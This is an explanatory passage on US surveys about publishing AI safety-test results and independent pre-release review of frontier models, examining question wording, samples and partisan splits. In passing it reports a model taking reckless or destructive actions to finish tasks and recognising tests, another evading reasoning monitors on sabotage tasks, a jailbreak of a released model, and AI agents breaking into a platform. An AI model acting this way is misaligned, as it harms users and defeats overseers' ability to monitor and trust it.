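# Public support for mandatory disclosure of AI safety-test results and independent review of the most powerful models

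## The two measures and the survey that asked about them together

Two proposals often come up in debates over how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI). One would require the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish the results of their safety tests. The other would require them to let an outside party examine such a model before they release it. Surveys in 2025 and 2026, most of them American, found large majorities for both. In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked the same sample of US adults about both proposals, and 89% favoured each.

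### Frontier models and what their developers test for

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models. As an example of what they can do, Anthropic, one of the leading developers, reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. There is no agreed cutoff for which models count as frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model no more than a year behind the best, while US state laws use the amount of computation in training, with thresholds starting above 10^26 operations.

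Before releasing a model, developers run safety tests to find out whether it can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. They report the results in a document called a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model that the company released on 9 June 2026, runs to more than 300 pages. Some of the tests concern chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known weapons and judges that it falls short of the threshold for new ones, though it says this judgement is much less clear than with earlier models. The model scored far higher than the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 at writing code that exploits software flaws. It remained well below Anthropic's human engineers at AI research, where the worry is that a model could speed up the building of its own successors.

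The longest part of the card covers alignment, or whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Testers found that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. They also found that it recognised at significant rates that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret.

Developers do publish findings that reflect badly on them. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. OpenAI's monitors read the step-by-step reasoning that its models write out as they work. When testers pushed Astra to evade these monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without triggering them.

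### Why a company's own results may not be enough

A company that tests its own product has an interest in the result, because it earns nothing from customers on a model it holds back. It also chooses most of the tests, writes up the findings and decides what counts as safe enough. The sums involved are large. In *The week that changed AI*, Nolan (2026) reported in the month of the Fable release that Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed to list its shares.

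That interest can matter even if nobody lies. A developer can choose an easier test or describe a borderline result favorably, and readers of the published document mostly cannot tell. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals an evaluation's precise conditions, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

An expert outsider can sometimes do better, and should be able to criticise a company on one occasion and support it on another. In May 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed what Anthropic had written about AI research in a risk report that February. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR wrote. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. According to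 Anthropic, METR's tests of Mythos 5 a month later were consistent with the company's conclusion on AI research.

Reviews like this already happen, but largely on the companies' terms. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested Mythos 5. Yet according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on confidential information. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for which a panel of experts graded AI companies, likewise found that the companies' safety frameworks (their written plans for limiting catastrophic risks) sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". Several of Brundage's co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that do such testing, including METR, so they have a stake in the argument too.

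Publishing safety-test results lets anyone read them, but the company still wrote them. Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone cannot produce well-founded trust, because many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. Outside reviewers can look at confidential material, but the public may then see only their conclusion. A law could require either measure without the other. Neither on its own gives anyone the power to stop a release, a power Verasight asked about separately.

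### Verasight's June 2026 survey

Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026 at its own expense. It emailed invitations to members of its standing panel. Some had joined the panel after Verasight wrote to random addresses or texted random people, and others through targeted online recruitment. Panel members earn points for each survey, which they can exchange for cash, gift cards or charitable donations. Verasight removed respondents who failed attention checks or rushed through, then weighted the remaining answers so that the sample matched the adult population on traits such as age, race, education, region, party and 2024 vote.

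The company gives a margin of error of ±2.8 percentage points. A simple random sample of 1,690 people would have a margin of ±2.4, and the difference comes from the weighting. Both margins apply to results near 50%. For a result of 89%, the weighted margin is about ±1.8.

That formula assumes random selection, and Verasight's panel is only partly random. In *We Replicated Pew Research Center's Recent Benchmarking Study*, Enns, Goranson and colleagues (2024) compare it most closely with opt-in panels, whose members sign up themselves. They checked answers from 4,047 panel members against 25 benchmarks, mostly official statistics such as those on home ownership and military service. The panel came closer to the benchmarks than three opt-in samples that the Pew Research Center had tested, and its answers differed from those of Pew's random samples by about 1.5 points on average. Verasight's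 own staff wrote the paper, and it mostly concerns facts about people's lives, whereas the June survey asked for opinions. Still, the panel would have to be very inaccurate for opinion to be closely divided when the survey found 89 against 11.

Verasight published the results in three places, with small differences between them. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) contains the toplines, which are the questions and the overall percentages for each. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), a report of 29 June, is the only one with results by party. It gives the survey dates as 18 to 29 June, which looks like a mistake, since the toplines and a later summary both give 18 to 19 June. That summary, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), has 80% where the toplines have 81% on one question, and 16% where they have 15% on another. Rounding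 would explain both differences. The percentages below follow the toplines wherever the three differ.

Respondents could answer the question "To what extent do you support or oppose each of the following AI regulations?" with "strongly support", "support", "oppose" or "strongly oppose". The disclosure item was "Requiring AI companies to publicly disclose the results of safety testing", which applied to "their most powerful AI systems". The review item would require companies to have those same systems "reviewed by independent, third-party evaluators before deployment". Another item would allow federal officials to stop the release of any system "found to pose a risk".

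| | Publish test results | Outside review before release | Federal power to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 55% | 53% | 45% |
| Support | 34% | 36% | 36% |
| **All in favour** | **89%** | **89%** | **81%** |
| All opposed | 11% | 12% | 19% |
| Democrats in favour | 90% | 91% | 83% |
| Republicans in favour | 88% | 87% | 80% |
| Aged 18–29 in favour | 83% | 84% | 80% |
| Aged 30–49 in favour | 88% | 86% | 77% |
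| Aged 50–64 in favour | 90% | 91% | 82% |
| Aged 65 and over in favour | 96% | 94% | 84% |

Democrats and Republicans appear to have given about the same answers. The gaps of two to four points between them are too small to rely on, because each group makes up only part of the 1,690 people surveyed. Answers differed more by age: 17% of people under 30 opposed mandatory disclosure, compared with 4% of those aged 65 and over, and strong support rose from 47% in the youngest group to 63% in the oldest. Even so, more than four in five of the youngest respondents supported each measure.

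Support was eight points lower for giving the government a veto than for informing people, and opposition was higher, at nearly a fifth. A large majority still supported the veto, even though it goes well beyond publication or review.

Verasight also asked how concerned people were about particular dangers. Nine in ten were very or somewhat concerned about AI-assisted cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure, 87% about AI help with biological or chemical weapons, and 85% about systems that humans can no longer control or shut down. Fewer, 65%, were concerned about the United States falling behind China in AI.

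### The dispute under way at the time

A federal power to block a release was a topical issue that week. On 9 June Anthropic released its new model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards against misuse for hacking and biology, and to a small number of vetted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Nolan recounts what followed. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. On 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before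 explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

The two sides were already on bad terms after a quarrel over Anthropic's Pentagon contract. Accounts differ on how sudden the order was. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign that it saw the export of Fable as a national security threat. Axios, in a report relayed by 9to5Mac, said the administration had already tried and failed to stop the release.

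In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to "block unsafe deployments", but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", which it said this order did not follow. The only regular procedure at the time came from an executive order of 2 June, which let federal officials vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Developers took part voluntarily, and the government was still working out the details, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

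Both models were still off when Verasight finished its fieldwork. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that stopped the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and it promised the government early access to future models for independent testing. Under the government's terms, set out in a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and reported in Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, and the Commerce Department could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments.

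Verasight's respondents did not know that outcome, and most seem to have known little about the dispute. Verasight asked whom they trusted more, if they "had to pick", to determine "whether the model is safe". The published questionnaire has no introduction that identifies the model or describes the dispute, although one of the answers names Anthropic. In response, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. That is unsurprising, since only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Verasight's June report opened with the two-to-one ratio in the government's favour, which is accurate but describes fewer than half of the respondents. Republicans favoured the government most strongly, by 38% to 9%.

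More people gave an opinion on a more general question. Asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% said the government and 15% said the companies, while 35% were not sure. Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%) were again almost equally likely to choose the government. Both figures are above the national 49%, so support must have been lower among people who identify with neither party.

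Respondents were also wary of AI companies that ask for rules, as Anthropic was doing that month. Verasight asked why AI companies have proposed regulations for their own industry. Only 9% thought the proposals were primarily meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were primarily meant to benefit the companies by favouring established firms and blocking competition. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and 33% were unsure or felt they had too little information. People under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% seeing company advantage as the main purpose, though they also supported mandatory disclosure the least.

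About a third of the sample or more took no view on each of these last three questions, which Verasight offered as an answer. The questions on disclosure and outside review offered only two levels of support and two of opposition, so both 89% figures include any respondents who had no opinion but chose support.

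## What a support percentage measures

A figure such as Verasight's 89% measures stated support, the share of respondents who picked a favourable answer from a fixed list when asked one question, worded one way. It does not measure intensity, or how strongly people hold a view, because it combines those who "strongly support" mandatory disclosure with those who only "support" it, who made up 34 of the 89 points. It also does not measure informed judgement, the view someone holds after learning what a proposal involves, or salience, how much an issue matters to someone compared with other issues.

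The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026, in which 24% had heard little or nothing about AI and 21% had not used it in the past month. Among those who had not used it, 71% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 2% were unsure. People can hold this view without knowing how a language model works, but it is a view about a principle and may not carry over to a particular law. People may also hold a view about AI without treating the issue as a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

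Stated support also depends on how the pollster puts the question. The factors that matter most are which answers respondents can give, how readily they agree with anything that sounds reasonable, what alternative they are offered, and whether they learn who is behind a proposal.

### The AI Policy Institute's eight questions

The AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group that wants more regulation of advanced AI, surveyed 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, a week before Verasight's survey, and reported a margin of error of ±4.2 percentage points. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), compares eight questions about government oversight. Five were forced choices between two policies. The other three described a single proposal, gave one argument from each side and asked whether respondents supported it. All eight included a "not sure" option.

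The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) contains the question wording, and the institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) contains the party and age figures shown below. The fourth column leaves out respondents who were unsure.

| Question | For oversight | Against, or for the alternative | For, among those who took a side | Democrats for | Republicans for | Aged 18–34 for | Aged 65 and over for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
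| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 91% | 82% | 77% | 75% | 84% |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 85% | 72% | 72% | 46% | 83% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | 78% | 74% | 62% | 55% | 78% |
| Formal review, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 77% | 76% | 64% | 53% | 79% |
| Required government review, or voluntary | 65% | 22% | 75% | 70% | 62% | 50% | 74% |
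| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | 77% | 64% | 66% | 44% | 74% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led | 62% | 24% | 72% | 67% | 61% | 49% | 75% |
| Government national-security testing | 59% | 23% | 72% | 56% | 65% | 51% | 64% |

Oversight won on all eight questions, by at least five to two. But none of them was about publishing test results, and the only outside reviewer in them was the government. Of the two policies Verasight asked about, they therefore bear only on independent review, and only on review by the government.

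Majorities of both parties favoured oversight on all eight questions. The AI Policy Institute calls partisan differences "negligible", which is a slight overstatement. It gives the widest gap in the study as 11 points, on export controls, but its own crosstabs show gaps of 12 points on two of the questions above and 17 on a temporary ban on more powerful AI. It also says that every oversight measure it tested has more than 65% support among Republicans, but four of these eight fall below that. One of its charts always puts the lower figure on the left, whichever party it belongs to, so the parties are easy to mix up. Support for a guaranteed "off switch" was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans.

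Democrats were less likely than Republicans to favour national-security testing by government experts (56% versus 65%). Part of the reason may be that the experts would work for the Trump administration.

Age made a larger difference. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 50% preferred required review, 28% preferred voluntary review, and 22% were unsure. In the same group, 46% supported mandatory testing before release and 32% opposed it. The sample included only 215 voters of that age. If weighting reduces precision as much for them as for the full sample, each of their percentages has a margin of error of about nine points, and the 14-point lead for mandatory testing has a margin of about 16. The survey therefore leaves some doubt about whether more young voters support mandatory testing than oppose it.

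The eight results are also less independent of one another than they look. The AI Policy Institute says it used split samples, in which different respondents get different wordings, but according to its crosstabs, every question went to the whole sample, and six of the eight were asked in a row. Someone who has just endorsed a formal review process might endorse required review in the next question just to be consistent.

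### When "not sure" is missing

The institute's figures can be used to estimate the effect of leaving out "not sure", as Verasight did on disclosure and outside review. On mandatory testing, 71% were in favour, 13% were opposed and 16% were unsure. If the institute had not offered "not sure" and the unsure had split in the same proportions as everyone else, support would have been 85% (71 out of 84). By the same calculation, support for a formal review process rises from 65%, with 19% opposed, to 77%, and support for national-security testing rises from 59%, with 23% opposed, to 72%.

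If the unsure respondents split like everyone else, the gap with Verasight's 89% shrinks from 18 points to 4 for mandatory testing, from 24 to 12 for formal review and from 30 to 17 for national-security testing. They might not split that way, but even if all of them had chosen support, the three figures would have been 87%, 80% and 77%. The missing "unsure" option could therefore explain at most 16 of the 18 points, 15 of the 24 and 18 of the 30, and something else must account for the rest.

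Several differences between the polls could explain their different results. The institute told respondents what critics say about each of these three proposals, for instance that testing could slow American AI development. Verasight did not. Verasight surveyed adults, while the institute surveyed likely voters. Most importantly, the polls asked about different proposals, and people may prefer publication or an independent evaluator to a government review. To separate these effects, a pollster would have to vary one factor at a time among randomly chosen groups, which neither the institute nor Verasight did.

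People choose a neutral or unsure answer when they have the option, as Verasight's respondents did on other questions in June. Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) reports that 27% chose "neither agree nor disagree" in a May survey. How many do so also depends on the subject. Only 1% of Annenberg's summer sample were unsure whether the government had done enough on AI. In the spring, 33% had been unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead, which is a harder question for most people.

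### Agreeing with whatever sounds reasonable

Many people will agree with a sensible-sounding statement if the question gives them no reason not to, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. In an AI Policy Institute survey, three statements presented without counterarguments drew the highest agreement: 86% of respondents wanted an off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Support for the eight proposals presented with arguments for and against ranged from 55% to 71%.

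Some of that difference must be real, because an off switch is easy to support. Researchers usually measure how much is real by giving a random half of the sample the opposite statement, but the institute did not do that. Another problem is that the statement on losing control makes two claims, that the risk is serious and that Congress should deal with it, so a person who accepts only one has no good answer.

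Opponents of state AI laws get similar results from the same format. TechNet, a self-described network of technology chief executives and senior executives (TechNet, 2025), commissioned the polling company Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. In TechNet's *National Tracking Poll* (2025), between 60% and just over 70% agreed with each of a series of statements in favour of one national standard. For example, 66% agreed that keeping up with 50 sets of state laws would make it harder for smaller companies to develop AI. Most voters seem willing to agree with statements written by either side.

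Regulation is popular in general, too. In another survey, Verasight found that 90% of respondents favoured at least some government regulation of AI. The figures were 91% for pharmaceuticals, 84% for stock trading and 75% for social media. Some of the support for any particular AI rule must come from this general approval.

Public support can extend to very demanding rules. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress had pollsters ask 2,000 adults whether AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 76% said yes, 12% said no and 12% were unsure, so 86% of those who took a side said yes. Taken literally, this requirement is far stricter than publishing test results or allowing independent review, because even a test that finds no danger cannot prove that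 there is none. Most of the 76% were probably endorsing caution and did not realize that such a rule would block nearly every release.

### The alternative on offer

Support for a policy in a forced choice depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute twice offered the same respondents a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, described in almost the same words. 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory safety standards. Similarly, the institute found that support for a ban on building data centres locally fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from data centres with no AI rules to data centres with AI guardrails.

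This affects the highest of the eight figures, the 78% who preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. Respondents who rejected the standards had to choose no additional regulation for the makers of AI models, and only 8% did. The question also gave no argument against standards, although the AI Policy Institute says its central questions included the counterargument. More people chose the alternative when it was less extreme, with 22% choosing voluntary government review and 24% choosing standards that companies set and check themselves.

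Earlier surveys suggest that mandates win by wide margins in large part because the alternative offered is "no regulation." Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* describes a January 2025 survey by the institute in which a much stricter mandate, requiring a government board to approve each model before release, still beat no regulation by 73% to 7%. According to the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), guardrails won by 81% to 8% in ten closely contested House districts in January 2026 and by 81% to 6% in eight states the following month. The samples differ, so small changes mean little, but whether the mandate includes a government veto does not seem to affect the result much. The 65% to 22% preference for required over voluntary review is more useful to a lawmaker deciding whether to make review compulsory, because companies were already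 submitting to voluntary testing.

The alternative a question offers also explains some poll results that look contradictory. TechNet asked respondents to choose between one national AI policy and "50 individual states" with their own, with no "not sure" option, and 75% chose the national policy. When the AI Policy Institute offered three positions, only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states regulate until Congress passes a law and 20% would let states set their own rules. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reports that 59% opposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. These results are consistent, because a voter can want one national policy and still want state laws until there is one.

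### Names in the question

Many people judge a proposal partly by who is behind it. Verasight tested this in its June survey with a bill that would make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public. At random, 841 respondents read that the proposal came from Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and the other 849 read only that it came from "a Senator". Verasight did not run this comparison for a testing rule.

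Support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it. Among Republicans, it fell from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's summary. His name also seems to have made opinions stronger on both sides. Strong support rose from 21% to 24% and strong opposition from 12% to 15%, while mild support fell from 48% to 40%.

Respondents were randomly assigned to see the name, so no other difference in wording can explain the results, but sampling error might. With samples of this size and Verasight's weighting, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about five points, so the overall drop is barely large enough to detect. The eleven-point drop among Republicans looks more reliable, with a margin of about ten points if Republicans were about a third of the sample.

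The experiment suggests, but does not prove, that support for testing rules could also become more partisan if one politician became closely associated with them. Taking half of a company's stock is a much more left-wing idea than testing its products, and Sanders is an unusually well-known sponsor. A testing bill could also have sponsors from both parties, and naming them might have no net effect on support or even increase it. Perhaps the more surprising result is the 69% support for giving the public half of the AI industry, from respondents who had four answers to choose from, heard no counterargument and could not say "not sure". The questions on disclosure and outside review had the same three features.

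Other pollsters have used names without a comparison group. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), which favours regulation, asked Republican voters to choose between two quotations. Of those voters, 71% chose Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise that things would "stay safe", and 12% chose former White House AI adviser David Sacks's line that the private sector should be allowed to "cook". The quotations differed in both speaker and message, so the result doesn't show which influenced the voters.

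### Who answers

In a probability sample, everybody in the population has a known chance of selection. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a panel recruited this way, for which the research organisation NORC drew US households at random from a national list, then contacted them by post, email and telephone, and in person. Other pollsters, such as those for Fox News (2026), draw names from voter records. People choose to join an opt-in panel, and pollsters can weight them to match the population on age or education, but not on whatever made them sign up.

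The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels from a supplier called Cint. Its margin of error of ±4.2 points, like Verasight's, assumes random selection and doesn't account for how panel members differ from other voters. As a check, the institute paid the polling company YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023, and it reports closely matching results. This is reassuring about Cint in particular, but YouGov's panel is also opt-in, so the check could miss a bias the two panels share.

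Annenberg's panel is a probability sample, and it also shows a clear majority for more regulation, so the majority is not just a product of opt-in panels. In the summer, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The share saying "too little" had barely changed from 65% in the spring, although most of the same people had become much more hostile to new data centres in their area over those months. The parties were further apart than in the institute's survey, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying "too little". But the question is about the government's performance, and Republicans may have judged a Republican government more leniently.

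The two kinds of survey disagree about young people. The institute found them much less supportive of oversight than older people, and Verasight found them somewhat less supportive of disclosure and review. In Annenberg's summer survey, however, 74% of those under 30 said the government had done too little, compared with 70% of those aged 65 and over. Young people were also more likely to expect AI's effect on the country to be negative, at 47% compared with 30% of the oldest group.

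One possible explanation is careless answering. Someone who clicks at random is as likely to oppose a popular idea as to support it, so careless answers pull lopsided results towards the middle. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 13% of voters aged 18 to 34 disagreed that there should be an off switch, compared with 2% of the oldest voters. The institute also kept people who had failed its attention checks, giving them a lower weight, whereas Verasight removed them. This is only a suspicion, because the age groups and the questions differ, and a young person could easily want more regulation of AI in general without wanting the federal government to review models. Still, the institute's figure of 50% support for required review among young voters may be too low.

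### Who pays for the poll

Most polls on AI safety rules come from organisations with a stake in the results. The AI Policy Institute has said it was founded partly to "gauge and shape public opinion", and its sister organisation lobbies. TechNet represents technology companies. Both can get a useful headline from real figures by choosing the questions and how to summarise the answers. In TechNet's poll, 68% agreed that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to spot security flaws and "should not set national security standards" for AI. TechNet's list of key findings drops the word "national" and makes the much broader claim that Americans do not want these authorities to set "security standards".

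Both organisations publish their full questionnaires, so anyone can check such things. TechNet's also show how one-sided statements affect people's answers. TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025), from June of that year, found that 71% preferred one national policy at the start and 76% did after a series of mostly one-sided statements about the trouble with state laws. In November the figure rose from 71% to 75%. The statements moved opinion by only four or five points, so many of the voters who disagreed at the start still disagreed afterwards.

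The wording of the question can change the percentage far more. In 2024 California legislators debated SB 1047, a bill to impose safety rules on developers of the largest AI models. That August the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll of 1,005 likely voters that found 28% in favour, 46% opposed and 26% neutral. According to *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents were told that the bill would create a state agency to "determine how AI models can be developed" and could cost "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars in fines if they ignored "state bureaucrats". They were also told that companies might leave California, and were given no argument in favour of the bill.

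The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which excludes nearly every small startup. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, said the question was about "a made-up bill no one is authoring". The Chamber replied that the wording came from the bill's text.

The AI Policy Institute had polled 1,000 Californians on the same bill in July. Its question, quoted in the AI Policy Institute (2024) crosstabs, described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they "did not take appropriate precautions". This description was sympathetic to the bill, but the question also gave the opponents' case, including the charge of "fear mongering". In the AI Policy Institute (2024) toplines, 59% were in favour and 20% were opposed.

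Critics also objected to the institute's wording, so in September it wrote a new questionnaire with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was sceptical of AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* quotes the main question. The question mentions audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general, along with the worry that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry and harm open-source AI. Among 1,018 likely voters, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

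Among those who took a side, support was 75% in the institute's July poll, 71% with the wording that Ball helped write, and 38% in the poll that the Chamber promoted. The wording Ball helped write deserves the most trust because both sides agreed to it and each had a chance to remove what it thought unfair. Its result is much closer to the institute's than to the Chamber's.

Another question in the joint poll named people on each side of the bill. The supporters included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Elon Musk. The critics included Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House, and London Breed, San Francisco's Democratic mayor. Only 48% sided with the supporters, and 33% sided with the critics. Support fell most among Democrats, from 68% on the main question to 50% on this one. Among Republicans it fell from 53% to 47%. The same people answered both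 questions, and the arguments changed along with the names, so this was not an experiment like Verasight's. But it did concern an AI safety bill, and support fell more in the party of the two politicians named as critics.

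## Support when costs and opposing arguments are stated

Supporting a safety rule in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, but an actual rule might delay useful products, raise prices or help a rival country. A lawmaker would want to know whether voters still favour the rule after hearing about these drawbacks. To find out, some pollsters mention a drawback in the question. Others have people read the case against a proposal before they answer, or make them choose between proposals that differ in several respects.

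### Slower development as the cost

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,202 US adults supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. The survey ran from 24 to 27 September 2026. Verasight had found nearly the same support for outside review, 89%, when asking about it without mentioning any cost.

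To most Americans, "even if it slows down AI development" may well have sounded like a point in the rule's favour, so this result is weak evidence that drawbacks make no difference to support. The pollsters also asked which of four views of what US AI companies should do came closest to the respondent's own, and 47% chose slowing down while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports a survey of 2,140 members of a probability panel, taken over almost the same days, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly.

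The answers of the other 23%, who chose neither stopping nor slowing down, are therefore more informative. Since 86% supported the standards and only 77% wanted companies to stop or slow down, at least nine points of the support came from this group, or at least about two in five of its members. That is decent evidence that some people support the standards despite a real drawback, but it is much weaker than the 86% to 9% result suggests.

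The 77% may be a little high. AP-NORC's question offered a middle answer, that the pace was about right, and 27% chose it. Quinnipiac offered two degrees of restraint and gave safety as a reason for the stricter one, which may have attracted people with only mild doubts about the pace.

The timing of the September poll also matters. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and by September the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the poll, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. People who expect harm from a technology give up little by waiting for it. Support might have been lower if the question had included a cost they would feel, such as a higher bill or a later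 medical treatment.

It is also unclear what respondents took "independent safety standards" to mean. The phrase could mean that an outside body writes the standards and each company checks its own compliance, or that an outside reviewer does the checking. The 86% therefore shows support for something looser than mandatory independent review. No advocacy group paid for the question, though, because Quinnipiac University funds all its polls, according to the method note to a July survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026).

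### Losing ground to China

Opponents of AI rules usually cite a more specific drawback. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears it would give China an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story about the Quinnipiac survey, reports that 69% of respondents thought it important to stay ahead of China.

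In the same survey, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. The two figures add up to 160%, so at least 60% of the sample must have called both guardrails and a lead over China important. People have to rank these aims only if a rule puts the lead at risk. The pollsters did not ask what people would want in that case, so the Bloomberg story is right that the ranking is unclear. They did find that 81% would put safety before innovation, but people may care little about innovation and still want to beat China for military reasons.

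AP-NORC also had people rate each aim separately, but its results show more about how much people value each one. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it of competing with China. Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control and to innovation, but differed more on competition with other countries. These ratings suggest that people care more about human control than about innovation or competing with China, but respondents did not have to trade one aim for another.

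The share of Americans who say US leadership in AI is important depends partly on which answers the pollster counts. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a survey of 2,000 people, asks whether the public sees AI as a contest the country must win, and answers "a resounding yes". In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% call US leadership extremely or very important, close to AP-NORC's figure. Quinnipiac's 69% probably also includes people who called it only somewhat important, as its 91% for guardrails does.

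*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research in April 2026. A majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if that meant potentially ceding the lead to China. The company had asked 2,299 voters a similar question in March 2025, when the stated cost was that American companies would become less competitive globally, and a majority also chose stricter rules. In that earlier survey, a majority supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's progress too, so voters cared about the race but ranked it below stricter rules.

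Republicans seem to find this choice harder. Swartz reports that majorities in every party group supported stricter rules in 2025, but for 2026 reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. Naming China in the question may have reduced Republican support somewhat, though opinion may also have shifted over the year, much of which the administration spent arguing against regulation.

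In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI development that would manage risks to the United States, and two in ten favoured rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). This wording probably raised support for caution, since few people like to think of themselves as against being careful. In May 2026, a Fox News poll left out China and asked which goal regulation should put first. Protecting the public was chosen by 80%, and promoting innovation by 19% (Balara, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). The margin was smaller, 69% to 19%, when the AI Policy Institute offered a choice between safety review and AI opportunity, with "not sure" as a third answer.

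None of these questions describes what losing the lead in AI would involve, and many people may think the United States has already lost it. According to the Pew Research Center, three times as many Americans say China is more advanced in AI as say the United States is, though many are unsure. Voters who believe China is ahead might see little left to lose from stricter rules, or might see an urgent need to catch up. The polls cannot distinguish these voters from those who think America leads and would knowingly risk that lead.

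### Hearing the case against first

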